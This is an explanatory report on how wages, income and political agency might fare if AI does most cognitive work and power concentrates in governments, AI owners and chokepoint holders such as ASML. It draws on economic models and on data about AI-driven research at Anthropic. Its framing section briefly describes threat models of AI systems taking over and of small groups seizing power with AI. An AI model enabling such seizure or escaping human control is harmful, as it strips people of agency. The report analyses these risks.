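# Human wellbeing and agency when AI does most cognitive work and a few hold the power

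## The scenario and its terms

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask what would become of ordinary people if artificial intelligence (AI) took over most cognitive work. They assume, at least to begin with, that AI systems do what their operators want, and ask who the operators are and what reason they would have to look after everyone else. This differs from the older worry that AI systems might escape human control. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats it as a very old political problem and says we have to ask who controls the humans in charge of AI, as well as whether humans control it.

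In the scenario, AI does most cognitive labour, which means thinking, writing, calculating, deciding and communicating rather than physical work. Companies and ministries that once hired analysts, programmers and lawyers buy computing power instead. Wages shrink as a share of national income, while the earnings of machines, software and scarce inputs grow. Most people live on something other than a salary, and the people who govern, own the AI, or control an input it cannot run without make the large economic decisions. Many writers call the technical threshold artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work employers now pay people to do. Some also include physical work.

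Governing elites are the people who direct the state, its revenue and its armed force. The Trump administration is a present-day example. It has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that when the heads of several AI companies called for slower AI development in September 2026, Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Owners are the people and institutions that hold equity in AI firms and in the capital that AI runs on. They include the shareholders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that KSL said could be the largest ever.

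A chokepoint is an input to AI that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot soon replace. The Dutch firm ASML holds one because it is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. Because others cannot supply the same thing, the holder of a chokepoint can collect economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Suppose a hypothetical supplier would keep making a machine at a price of $100 million, which covers research costs and a normal profit, but sells it for $180 million because nobody else makes one. The extra $80 million is rent, which the supplier would lose in an ordinary market because a competitor would undercut its price.

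These groups overlap. A government can own shares, and a chip firm's shareholders are both owners and chokepoint holders. Carvalho explores, but does not predict, a catastrophic scenario in which the overlap grows. In this scenario, if advanced AI continues to require heavy capital spending and proprietary knowledge, security concerns could turn the biggest AI companies into public-private partnerships inside the security state, making it hard to distinguish owners from officials.

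The debate in its present form is recent. In December 2024 Rudolf Laine published an essay on capital after AGI, arguing that once AI can replace labour, money buys results more easily and people without money lose most of their bargaining power. Two longer works followed in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, described a slow loss of human influence that requires no seizure of power. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Laine, compared income from AI to the oil income that frees some rulers from having to invest in their people. The underlying idea is older. Carvalho, whose essay appeared within weeks of Laine's, thanks students in his 2018 and 2020 courses for comments on his early thoughts about it.

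### Three versions

Writers on this subject often conflate three different futures, and some of their disagreements arise because they have different ones in mind.

In the cognitive version, AI does most cognitive labour while people still nurse, build, drive, cook and stand guard. Carvalho argues that this alone would break with the history of automation. The machines of the industrial revolution took over certain manual tasks that people were never especially good at, and workers moved up to jobs that required intelligence. If AI outcompetes them at those jobs too, they cannot move up again. They could still move into physical work, but they would have to compete with the people already doing it.

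The full-automation version adds robots. Carvalho points out that the physical counterpart of AGI would be a general-purpose mobile robot, able to do a wide range of jobs in homes and factories, and that the industrial revolution never came close to producing one. His darkest claims depend on combining capable AI with humanoid robots. A country's output and military strength would then no longer depend on the size of its population, he writes, and elites would have a motive to undo public education and none to support a basic income. He presents all this as a tail risk, a bad outcome worth tracing because it is possible, rather than a forecast.

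In the seizure version, a small group uses AI to take political power for itself. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) lists this route separately from AI systems taking over and from AI making the world too complex for people to understand or steer. Seizure and near-total automation could each occur without the other. A group could in principle capture a state while most citizens still had jobs, if AI replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally requires. A country could also automate nearly everything and still hold elections that decide who governs.

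Different claims depend on different versions of the scenario. Falling pay for office workers and a shift of income from wages to owners require only the cognitive version. So does the worry that people who rely on AI for their decisions will lose the habit of making them, which could happen well before anyone loses a job. Chokepoint rents require less, only heavy demand for scarce chips.

The claim that workers in general lose their leverage requires full automation. Leverage here means the ability to harm the interests of those in power by withdrawing work, taxes, obedience or votes. Electricians, nurses and lorry drivers still have it as long as they can stop a city by staying at home. The comparison with oil states holds partly when only cognitive work is automated. A state that relies largely on income tax from salaried professionals would lose much of its revenue, but if it still needs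 human builders and soldiers, it has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and trained. The claim that citizens could no longer remove their rulers requires either a seizure of power or the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Carvalho's argument that AI will concentrate the economy in a few companies depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leaders. He says that his other two mechanisms, the breaking of democratic institutions and a collapse in human productivity, do not depend on this. If anyone could build AI cheaply, his argument for a few dominant owners would therefore fail, but much of his account of what happens to everyone else would still hold.

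### Wellbeing, agency and the loss of power

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes. Researchers measure it by mood, satisfaction with life as a whole, sense of purpose, and mental and physical health. Agency is the ability to make choices that shape one's own life (personal agency) or public affairs (political agency).

A person can have high wellbeing without much agency. For example, a woman might live comfortably on an income her government pays her out of its AI revenue. She eats well, sees a doctor when she needs one and spends her days with friends. But she has no vote, the ruler can stop the payments at any time, and she has no leverage over him because he doesn't depend on anything she does. She is doing fine on most measures of wellbeing, but she has no political agency, and her personal agency lasts only as long as the payments do.

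Bales offers terms for describing whether someone has lost power, and what kind. He developed them for the case of AI systems taking over, but they also apply to human rulers with one adjustment. He distinguishes power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not do, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, and above all to build a flourishing life. Power-over need not disempower anyone. A decent basketball coach, for example, decides who trains how and who plays where, with the team's consent and for the team's good. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate. "Incapacitation" is the loss of the power to make a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning. "Disenfranchisement" is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

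The woman with the stipend is not incapacitated, but whether she is dominated is disputed, as Bales reports. On the view he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the mere ability to control someone is enough, even if the ruler never uses it. That ability tends to be illegitimate because the ruler could use it against her interests or without regard to them, so on this view she is dominated however kind the ruler is. Bales also discusses two accounts of when actually exercising power dominates someone. On the stricter account, it does unless the powerful party acts for the other person's benefit. On the looser one, it does not if the person in fact benefits. A ruler who pays people to keep them quiet therefore dominates them on the stricter account but may not on the looser one. Bales leans to the stricter account and adds that one must then weigh the harm of domination against whatever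 good comes with it. That seems the more useful way to think about a generous but unaccountable state, because it considers people's comfort and their subjection separately.

This report adjusts Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, which applies to humanity as a species. Under that definition, a world run on the whims of a single human dictator would not count, because a human would still be in control. In a future where a few people hold power, the relevant loss is the narrower one in which most people would have no influence over common affairs while some would have a great deal.

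Bales also rejects the argument that power is a contest, so one party's gain must be another's loss. This is true of domination, which requires someone to be dominated, but not of power-to. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients she cures may also be able to do more. Similarly, owners who gain enormous capacities from AI do not weaken anyone else just by gaining them. Others are harmed only if something further happens. The owners might buy up scarce resources such as land or electricity, use their new capacities to pressure others, or change the world in ways that make it less hospitable. A sound argument about the harms of concentrated power has to explain this further step, and many accounts don't explain it well enough.

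### How near the cognitive version is

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed several measures, including how much AI research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the method. Anthropic used a scale that the research group Epoch AI had developed, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and it reached AL5 in none of it. Anthropic compiled these figures from its internal records, including Slack messages, and has an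 interest in how they look.

An outside assessment of the speed of that research, though not of the 26% figure, followed on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's main finding was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants.

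Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR, in interviews and informal polls, that it made them about twelve times as productive. Why would twelvefold workers produce only twofold progress? Self-reports may simply be too rosy. But there is also a structural reason, which The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* mentions under the name of Amdahl's law: the part of a process that does not speed up limits the whole. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes no faster, the total speed-up is

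$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If half the work goes twelve times faster and the rest stays at the same speed, the whole job goes about 1.8 times faster. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic, though The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck there. The same arithmetic applies to any office where AI writes the drafts and a person still has to sign them.

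Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, and he promised the company's own analysis within weeks. His reasons may well be good, but the public still depends on the company's judgement about what it may know.

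AI research is also not representative of cognitive work in general. AI researchers build the tools, know their weaknesses and work mostly in code, which a machine can test. In the wider economy, a US Census Bureau survey of businesses found that about 22% of firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. A firm can use AI without replacing anybody, so employment records are the better test of replacement. The cognitive version of the scenario has not arrived, although something like it is visibly developing in one unusual workplace.

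Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance, but the measured trend favours those who expect faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics by April, before METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's numbers puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successors without human help) less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. OpenAI's target date for an AI system that can advance AI research is March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

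Others expect much less. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, records disagreement over how likely rapid automation of AI research is. Some participants saw AI in the laboratory as a mundane extension of existing software. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whom Carvalho quotes, wrote in 2023 that AI would probably lower many people's wages but not bring about a future without work. Both judgements predate the acceleration of the past year, so they are now weaker evidence about the trend. They could still prove right about the economy as a whole, which has often been slow to put laboratory advances to use.

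The futures Anthropic describes, as summarised by The Decoder, include a stall caused by shortages of energy or chips, which the company thinks unlikely, and full self-improvement by AI. Anthropic believes it is on a path between the two, where people still direct the work and a company of 100 does what once took 10,000 or more. This is the cognitive version as seen from inside a firm, and what happens to the other 9,900 people depends on whether demand for the firm's products grows as fast as its output. None of these forecasts gives a date for robots that could do a nurse's or an electrician's job, so they are little help in estimating when full automation might come.

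## Wages when AI does most cognitive work

Imagine an economy of 100 workers in which 60 do cognitive work and 40 do physical work. AI then learns to do everything the 60 do and nothing that the 40 do. What happens to pay depends largely on how much cognitive work the AI supplies, and a small made-up model shows by how much. Let output be

$$Y = C^{0.6} \times P^{0.4}$$

where *C* is cognitive input and *P* is physical input. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Its convenient property is that, when firms compete, cognitive input always earns 60% of income and physical input 40%. At the start 60 people share the 60% and 40 people share the 40%, so everyone earns the same. The model contains no land, machines or buildings, so the labour share (the part of national income that pays for work) starts at 100%. In real economies it is closer to two-thirds.

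Now suppose AI takes over all of *C* and the 60 cognitive workers move to physical work, raising *P* from 40 to 100. This generously assumes that they move immediately and are as good at the work as anyone else. The 100 workers now share 40% of output, so each gets 0.4% instead of 1%, and pay stays the same only if output grows 2.5-fold.

If the AI supplies as much cognitive work as the 60 people did, output grows by only 44%, because those people now do other work, and the wage falls to about 0.58 of its old level. Electricians earn less too, even though AI can't do their work, because former office workers now compete for it. If *C* rises 2.5-fold, the wage stays at its old level. If *C* rises tenfold, output is 5.7 times as high and the wage is about 2.3 times as high. In all three cases, the labour share falls from 100% to 40%.

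So pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. In the tenfold case, workers earn more than twice what they used to, and whoever owns the AI takes in about 3.4 times the output of the old economy. The wage is the better guide to whether people can pay their bills, and the labour share to who could outbid them for a house or pay for an election campaign.

The result also depends on how easily firms can swap cognitive for physical input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. A lower elasticity means that firms find it harder to replace one input with the other. The table shows the result for three elasticities, with the same starting economy.

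| Elasticity of substitution | Cognitive input unchanged | Cognitive input up 2.5-fold | Cognitive input up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to swap) | wage 0.28, labour share 21% | wage 1.0, labour share 40% | wage 3.3, labour share 73% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | wage 0.58, labour share 40% | wage 1.0, labour share 40% | wage 2.3, labour share 40% |
| 2 (easy to swap) | wage 0.78, labour share 51% | wage 1.0, labour share 40% | wage 1.6, labour share 25% |

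The middle column is the same in every row because both inputs have grown 2.5-fold, so neither has become scarcer relative to the other. In the other columns, the top row has the most extreme values. A hospital that needs a nurse at every bedside is like the top row. It can't use many more good diagnoses without more nurses, so nurses become very valuable, but if the number of diagnoses doesn't grow, extra nurses add very little. A warehouse is more like the bottom row, since better routing software lets fewer people move the same goods.

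The exercise makes the transition look better than it would be because it starts everyone on the same wage. Many of the people AI would displace first earn much more than a warehouse worker. A lawyer who becomes a driver could take a large pay cut even if drivers' wages had doubled.

### When machines can do the physical work too

The good outcomes in that table all depend on physical work that only people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out what happens as machines become able to do more of that work. They split human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to do each task. The most complex task that machines can do at a given time sets a threshold, which rises over time. A firm can use either people or capital (machines, software and computing power) for tasks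 below the threshold, but only people for tasks above it. The threshold can cover physical tasks too, since walking over uneven ground takes a lot of computation even though it feels effortless to us.

Each step of automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, because plentiful capital replaces scarce labour in one more task, and some of that gain reaches workers. It also crowds people into the tasks that remain, where each additional person adds less. Korinek and Suh show that for a given stock of capital the gain dominates early on and the crowding dominates later, so wages rise and then fall. Workers lose their scarcity altogether once

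$$\text{share of tasks automated} \geq \frac{K}{K+L}$$

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, in units that make one of each equally productive at a task both can do. Past that point a worker and a unit of capital are interchangeable at the margin, and they earn the same.

In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital per worker and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% as the machines' share rises from around 83% to 91%. People still do the remaining tasks, about a tenth of the total, but there are far too many workers for them. If the real curve is anything like this, wages could peak shortly before they collapse, and we could infer little about future wages from high current ones.

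Investment pushes the other way. More capital per worker makes workers scarce again, so the outcome is a race between automation and capital accumulation. Korinek and Suh simulated it four times:

- When the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up.
- When machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and collapse before the 20 years are up. Output then grows by 18% a year while wages stand still.
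- When full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- When a burst of automation takes over a large block of tasks (cognitive jobs are their example) and a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse as in the five-year case but start to recover around year nine, once capital has caught up.

The fourth run is closest to a scenario where AI does most cognitive work. It suggests that even a temporary collapse in wages could last for much of a decade.

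Under the parameters that Korinek and Suh chose, wages "collapse" from about 1.40 to a floor of 0.50, a little over a third of their initial level, and stay there. Under the same parameters, if some tasks always remain for people, wages can keep rising as long as the human share of tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year. The parameters are illustrative, so I wouldn't put any weight on the 18%.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs an input whose supply is fixed, such as minerals, and that input accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the gentle first scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If AI also automates research, everything becomes more productive, and wages can rise again after a collapse even as labour's share of income shrinks. Korinek and Suh find both effects plausible but have no model that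 combines them, so their work doesn't settle whether wages rise or fall in the long run.

They also consider a government that slows automation to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who cared only about wages would start slowing automation in year 14. Wages would then keep growing exponentially, but the economy would eventually forgo almost 100% of the output it could have had. Even a planner who cares a great deal about workers might prefer to let automation continue and share the proceeds.

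### Wages tied to the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks at where such an economy ends up. He assumes that a finite amount of compute (computing power) can do any job, including physical jobs through computer-controlled machines, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price soars. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests that this includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design, judicial work and possibly academic economics.

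AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because a fixed number of humans would otherwise hold back an ever-growing stock of compute. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, simply because the compute has better uses. Neither group of workers can earn more than

$$\text{price of compute} \times \text{compute needed to do the job}$$

since an employer facing a higher wage would buy the compute instead. Suppose that doing a translator's job takes 10 units of compute, and that each unit could produce $3,000 a year elsewhere in the economy. The translator then earns at most $30,000. In Restrepo's model the price of compute settles at a constant level, so she earns no more than that when the economy is a hundred times larger.

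This is why labour's share of income tends to zero. It can't exceed the compute needed to replace all human workers, divided by the sum of that compute and all machine compute. Restrepo puts a human brain at between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per second, and the long-run potential of machines at up to $10^{54}$. If machines reached that upper figure, the labour share of eight billion people would be less than one part in $10^{26}$.

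With his figure for the machines that exist now, about $10^{21}$, the formula gives a very different answer. Eight billion brains come to between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $8 \times 10^{27}$, thousands to millions of times more than the machines. The ceiling on the labour share would be above 99.9%, too high to have any practical effect. On his numbers, machine capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the present. At that pace it would take roughly two to four decades to match human brains, at which point the ceiling would be 50%. That extrapolation is crude, and it could easily be too slow because it assumes that AI needs as much computation as a brain does. A computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain needs vastly more, and the wage ceiling is lower for jobs that need less compute.

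Restrepo is more cheerful than Korinek and Suh about total pay. He argues that AGI can't reduce the sum of all wages below its pre-AGI level, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before. If they would produce more there than they earn outside, a competitive economy would already have moved them. (He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the argument stands or falls on its own.)

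Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but end up no lower than before in Restrepo's because the two models start from different places. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute, where people produce everything by their own labour. Korinek and Suh's wage after the collapse is also exactly what people would earn if machines did nothing. But workers now have a lot of machinery to work with, and they earn far more than they would without it. To keep their present wages, the people in the zone would need tractors, buildings and land, and would have to bid for them against AI companies. Restrepo accepts that his argument breaks down if the economy relies on other finite resources. He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and the returns to such resources would still rise when added together, though this second point reassures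 only people who own some land.

The total also doesn't show which workers lose. Restrepo expects people to shift gradually from one task to another if compute is the constraint. If algorithms are the constraint and compute is plentiful, he expects firms to adopt each breakthrough immediately. Workers then take a sudden pay cut when AI can do their last remaining task, while those whose tasks AI can't yet do temporarily earn a large premium.

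### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage says that two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. The principle is correct, and people often cite it to argue that there will always be work for humans, but it implies much less than they tend to think.

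Suppose an hour of compute can produce either 100 units of research or 20 units of bookkeeping, while a person can produce one unit of either in an hour. The AI gives up five units of research for every unit of bookkeeping and the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping and should do that job. But if an hour of compute rents for $2, the AI could do a unit of bookkeeping for 10 cents, so the person's job pays at most 10 cents an hour, which isn't enough to live on.

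Restrepo adds that even the division of labour between humans and AI may not last. When one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. An AI economy with growing compute would do its own bookkeeping as well as its research, and a human bookkeeper's wage would equal the value of the compute his work saved.

For comparative advantage to protect living standards, compute must stay expensive because it has so many valuable uses, and doing human jobs with AI must take a lot of it. Necessities must also stay cheap relative to people's wages. Cheap AI labour would help with this for most goods, but it would help least with those that depend on land and energy, which data centres and factories also use.

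### Will people keep paying for other people?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson offers a different reply in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He was answering an essay by Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell, who argued that once capital can fully substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest when that happened, or to their heirs. Thompson points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, and that the generations in between found new and better-paid work that nobody could have predicted. He expects this to happen again because people want other people. He argues that they will prefer human lovers, podcasters and artists, and that good AI art will make human art more valuable.

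Carvalho's point weakens the farming precedent, since displaced workers can't move up again if AI also outcompetes them at the next jobs. Thompson's stronger argument is the preference for people, but his evidence for it is thin. He relies mostly on his own experience, and also notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made video, had slipped to 59th in the App Store, behind at least ten social apps full of human content.

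Still, suppose Thompson is right, and suppose people spend a tenth of all income on human-made goods and services while machines make everything else. The labour share is then 10%. If the economy has grown tenfold, total pay equals today's national income, about 1.5 times what workers now receive. If the economy has only doubled, total pay is about 30% of what it is now. His argument therefore works well if spending on human work keeps pace with a fast-growing economy, but fails if people want a roughly fixed amount of human company and spend the rest of their growing incomes on other things.

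Thompson's own trade is a poor model for mass employment because one podcast can serve a million listeners as easily as a thousand. Nursing, teaching and waiting tables take an hour of someone's time for every hour of service, but these jobs depend on customers who can afford them. If most income goes to a few owners, they may spend lavishly on portraits and private tutors, but they can use only a limited number of each. Transfers that replaced lost wages would spread demand for human services across more people.

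Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is absolute. He asks whether readers would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, had perfect knowledge of the client and was available at any hour. He argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, so even a therapist's wage has a ceiling, though perhaps a high one. If some clients would refuse any AI simply because it isn't a person, no amount of compute could replace their human therapist, and the ceiling wouldn't apply. I don't think anyone knows how many such clients there are, since nobody has yet had to choose.

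Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after machines could do everything. Customers would have to be able to tell humans from machines, however, and Korinek and Suh mention a robot priest that makes deliberate mistakes to pass for human. *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, by Dorrell, cites the economist Daniel Susskind, who suggests that we might also prefer human teachers and psychologists, and might feel morally obliged to keep a human involved in the work of doctors and politicians. Susskind accepts that these limits could shift as AI improves. Workers can also try to set limits themselves, but Dorrell reports that US dockworkers who struck for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries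 won only protection against fully automated equipment.

### Early employment data

The best-known evidence so far concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers of the same age in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. In the August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had followed the path of their peers in less exposed ones.

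The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the other 60%. The 19% is the gap between these two groups, not the share of jobs young people lost, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Across workers of all ages, the researchers found little or no difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

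The gap seems to be widening. Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* puts it at 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. Other figures for last year include 13% in The Indian Express and 16% in the November 2025 version of the study, which controlled for shocks to individual firms. Comparing figures from different sources is therefore not a reliable way to measure the change. Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed more of them, and the researchers see the effect much more in the number of jobs than in pay.

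According to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), the gap persists when the researchers account for remote work and higher interest rates, two possible causes other than AI. It also persists when they leave out technology companies and computing occupations. Remote work could matter because people can do many of the jobs most exposed to AI from home, and a firm that finds it hard to train beginners at a distance might hire fewer of them with or without AI. Higher interest rates discourage firms from expanding, but the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

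The researchers call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread, and the ADP sample shows bigger gaps than national surveys do. I think AI probably accounts for part of the 19%, but that we can't yet tell how much from the data.

Newsit also notes that unemployment has not risen generally. This is only partly reassuring, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and ends up working in a café counts as employed. The 10% growth in less exposed jobs would be consistent with many young people making that kind of switch. This resembles the move from cognitive to physical work in the 100-worker economy, although the published figures don't show whether the same people moved. In the model, everyone finds a job immediately and only wages adjust, whereas real firms seem to have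 left pay unchanged and closed vacancies.

The occupations where young people are losing ground rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals. Workers with more experience have gained jobs in occupations that rely on what people learn through practice and mentoring. It may make sense for a single firm to stop hiring beginners and keep its experienced workers. But if every firm does so, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experienced, and in twenty years employers will be short of such workers unless AI can also do the work that people learn through practice.

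## How income reaches owners and chokepoint holders

When an employer replaces staff with AI, some of the money it used to pay in wages goes to a chain of suppliers. Suppose a law firm spends a dollar on a program that reviews contracts. In this made-up example, the program's maker keeps 30 cents and pays 70 to the developer of the AI model that reads the contracts. The developer keeps 25 cents and pays 45 to a cloud company, which runs the model in its data centres. The cloud company keeps 10 cents, spends 5 on power and land, and pays 30 to a chip designer such as Nvidia. The designer keeps 20 cents and pays 10 to the factories that make its chips and memory. The factories spend one of those cents on machines from ASML.

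ASML gets the least, although nobody could make the most advanced chips without its machines. The table shows roughly how hard it would be to replace the suppliers at each step.

| Step | Main suppliers | What a new rival would need |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Thousands of firms | Weeks or months, and access to someone else's model |
| Leading AI models | A handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Billions of dollars' worth of computing and experienced researchers |
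| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, plus smaller rivals | A year or more to build each large data centre |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD; Google and Amazon design chips for their own clouds | Several years for a good chip and the software to go with it |
| Advanced memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Several years |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC for most of the best chips; Samsung and Intel are behind | Years to build a plant, and longer to match TSMC's quality |
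| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML only | Probably more than a decade |
| Power and land | Many worldwide, but few at any one site | Often several years for a large grid connection |

Having no competitors doesn't guarantee the highest margin. ASML was the only one of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia without a competitor, but it had the lowest gross margin, which is the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the product. ASML's was about 51% in 2024, compared with about 56% for TSMC that year and about 75% for Nvidia in the year to January 2025. One likely reason is that ASML sells to a few large chipmakers and depends on them almost as much as they depend on it. These figures are old for such a fast-moving industry, and gross margin is not the same as rent because firms must pay for research out of it.

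### Where the rent settles

If an hour on an AI chip is worth $10 to customers and costs $4 to provide, counting every step in the chain, scarcity determines who gets the other $6. If there are plenty of model developers and data centres but too few chips, developers and cloud companies bid up the price of chips until chip sellers get most of the $6. If chips then become plentiful and electricity runs short, the money goes to whoever already has a grid connection. If nothing is scarce, competition drives the price down to $4 and customers keep the full $6.

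Rent therefore moves to whichever input is hardest to expand at the time. Computing power seems to be that input now. Patel, interviewing the economists Philip Trammell and Alex Imas, noted that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better. He attributes this to smarter models, which make each hour of computing more valuable. The price rise is unusual. Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown enormously. Trammell's pessimistic reading of Moore's law is that the value of a computation halves every 18 months because we keep running out of good uses for it. If that happened with AI, chip owners would have far more computing to sell but might earn less from it.

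Competition between models also pushes prices down. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them, make it hard to charge much for a model that is only slightly better. Imas told Patel that if open models stay six or nine months behind the best, everyone will have AGI six or nine months after the first company does. But running an open model still takes chips and electricity. If these are scarce, open models would move rent from model developers to hardware owners, and customers might gain less than they expect.

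Imas compares electricity with social media. An electricity company may be a local monopoly, but most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and firms who used it, whereas social media platforms kept the rents. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, add that the railways enriched people who could now ship goods cheaply more than they enriched railway owners, although the developers of a new technology tend to keep more of the gains than an average firm. AI could follow either pattern. It would be more like social media if models learned on the job, because the company with the most users would then improve fastest and its rivals might never catch up.

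Business customers don't necessarily keep their savings either. A law firm that halves its costs with an AI tool can raise its profits for a while, but if other firms buy the same tool, they will compete on fees and the benefit will pass to their clients. The clients gain as consumers even if some of them have lost their jobs.

### States and small countries

A government can use a chokepoint without owning any part of it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips, and of much chipmaking equipment, to China. It also claims authority over some foreign products that rely on American technology, including products made in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Governments can also use licences to raise revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission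 to make them.

The Netherlands holds a chokepoint through ASML despite having only about 18 million people. ASML's advantage comes from decades of engineering experience, and the world buys only a few dozen extreme-ultraviolet machines a year, which leaves a second maker little chance of recovering its development costs. ASML needs mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources that it makes in California, so governments other than the Dutch one can also interfere with its sales.

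Chokepoint holders can lose their position. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, and if AI speeds up engineering, a lead that took decades to build might be lost much faster.

Owning natural resources may bring in less than expected. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil, but Trammell and Patel say that only about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, with few signs of a rise. Foreigners also own much of what poor countries have, including about half of South Africa's resources. Poor countries have usually caught up by importing machinery and know-how that make their abundant labour more productive. If machines can replace that labour, incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Countries outside the supply chain would need to buy shares in it, and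 Trammell told Patel that these countries should start now, through sovereign wealth funds or subsidies that help citizens invest.

### Who owns the capital

In 2023, according to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public company shares held by households. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. So of every $100 in dividends that public companies pay American households, $54 goes to the top 1% and $1 to the bottom half. The average household in the top 1% gets about 2,700 times as much as the average one in the bottom half.

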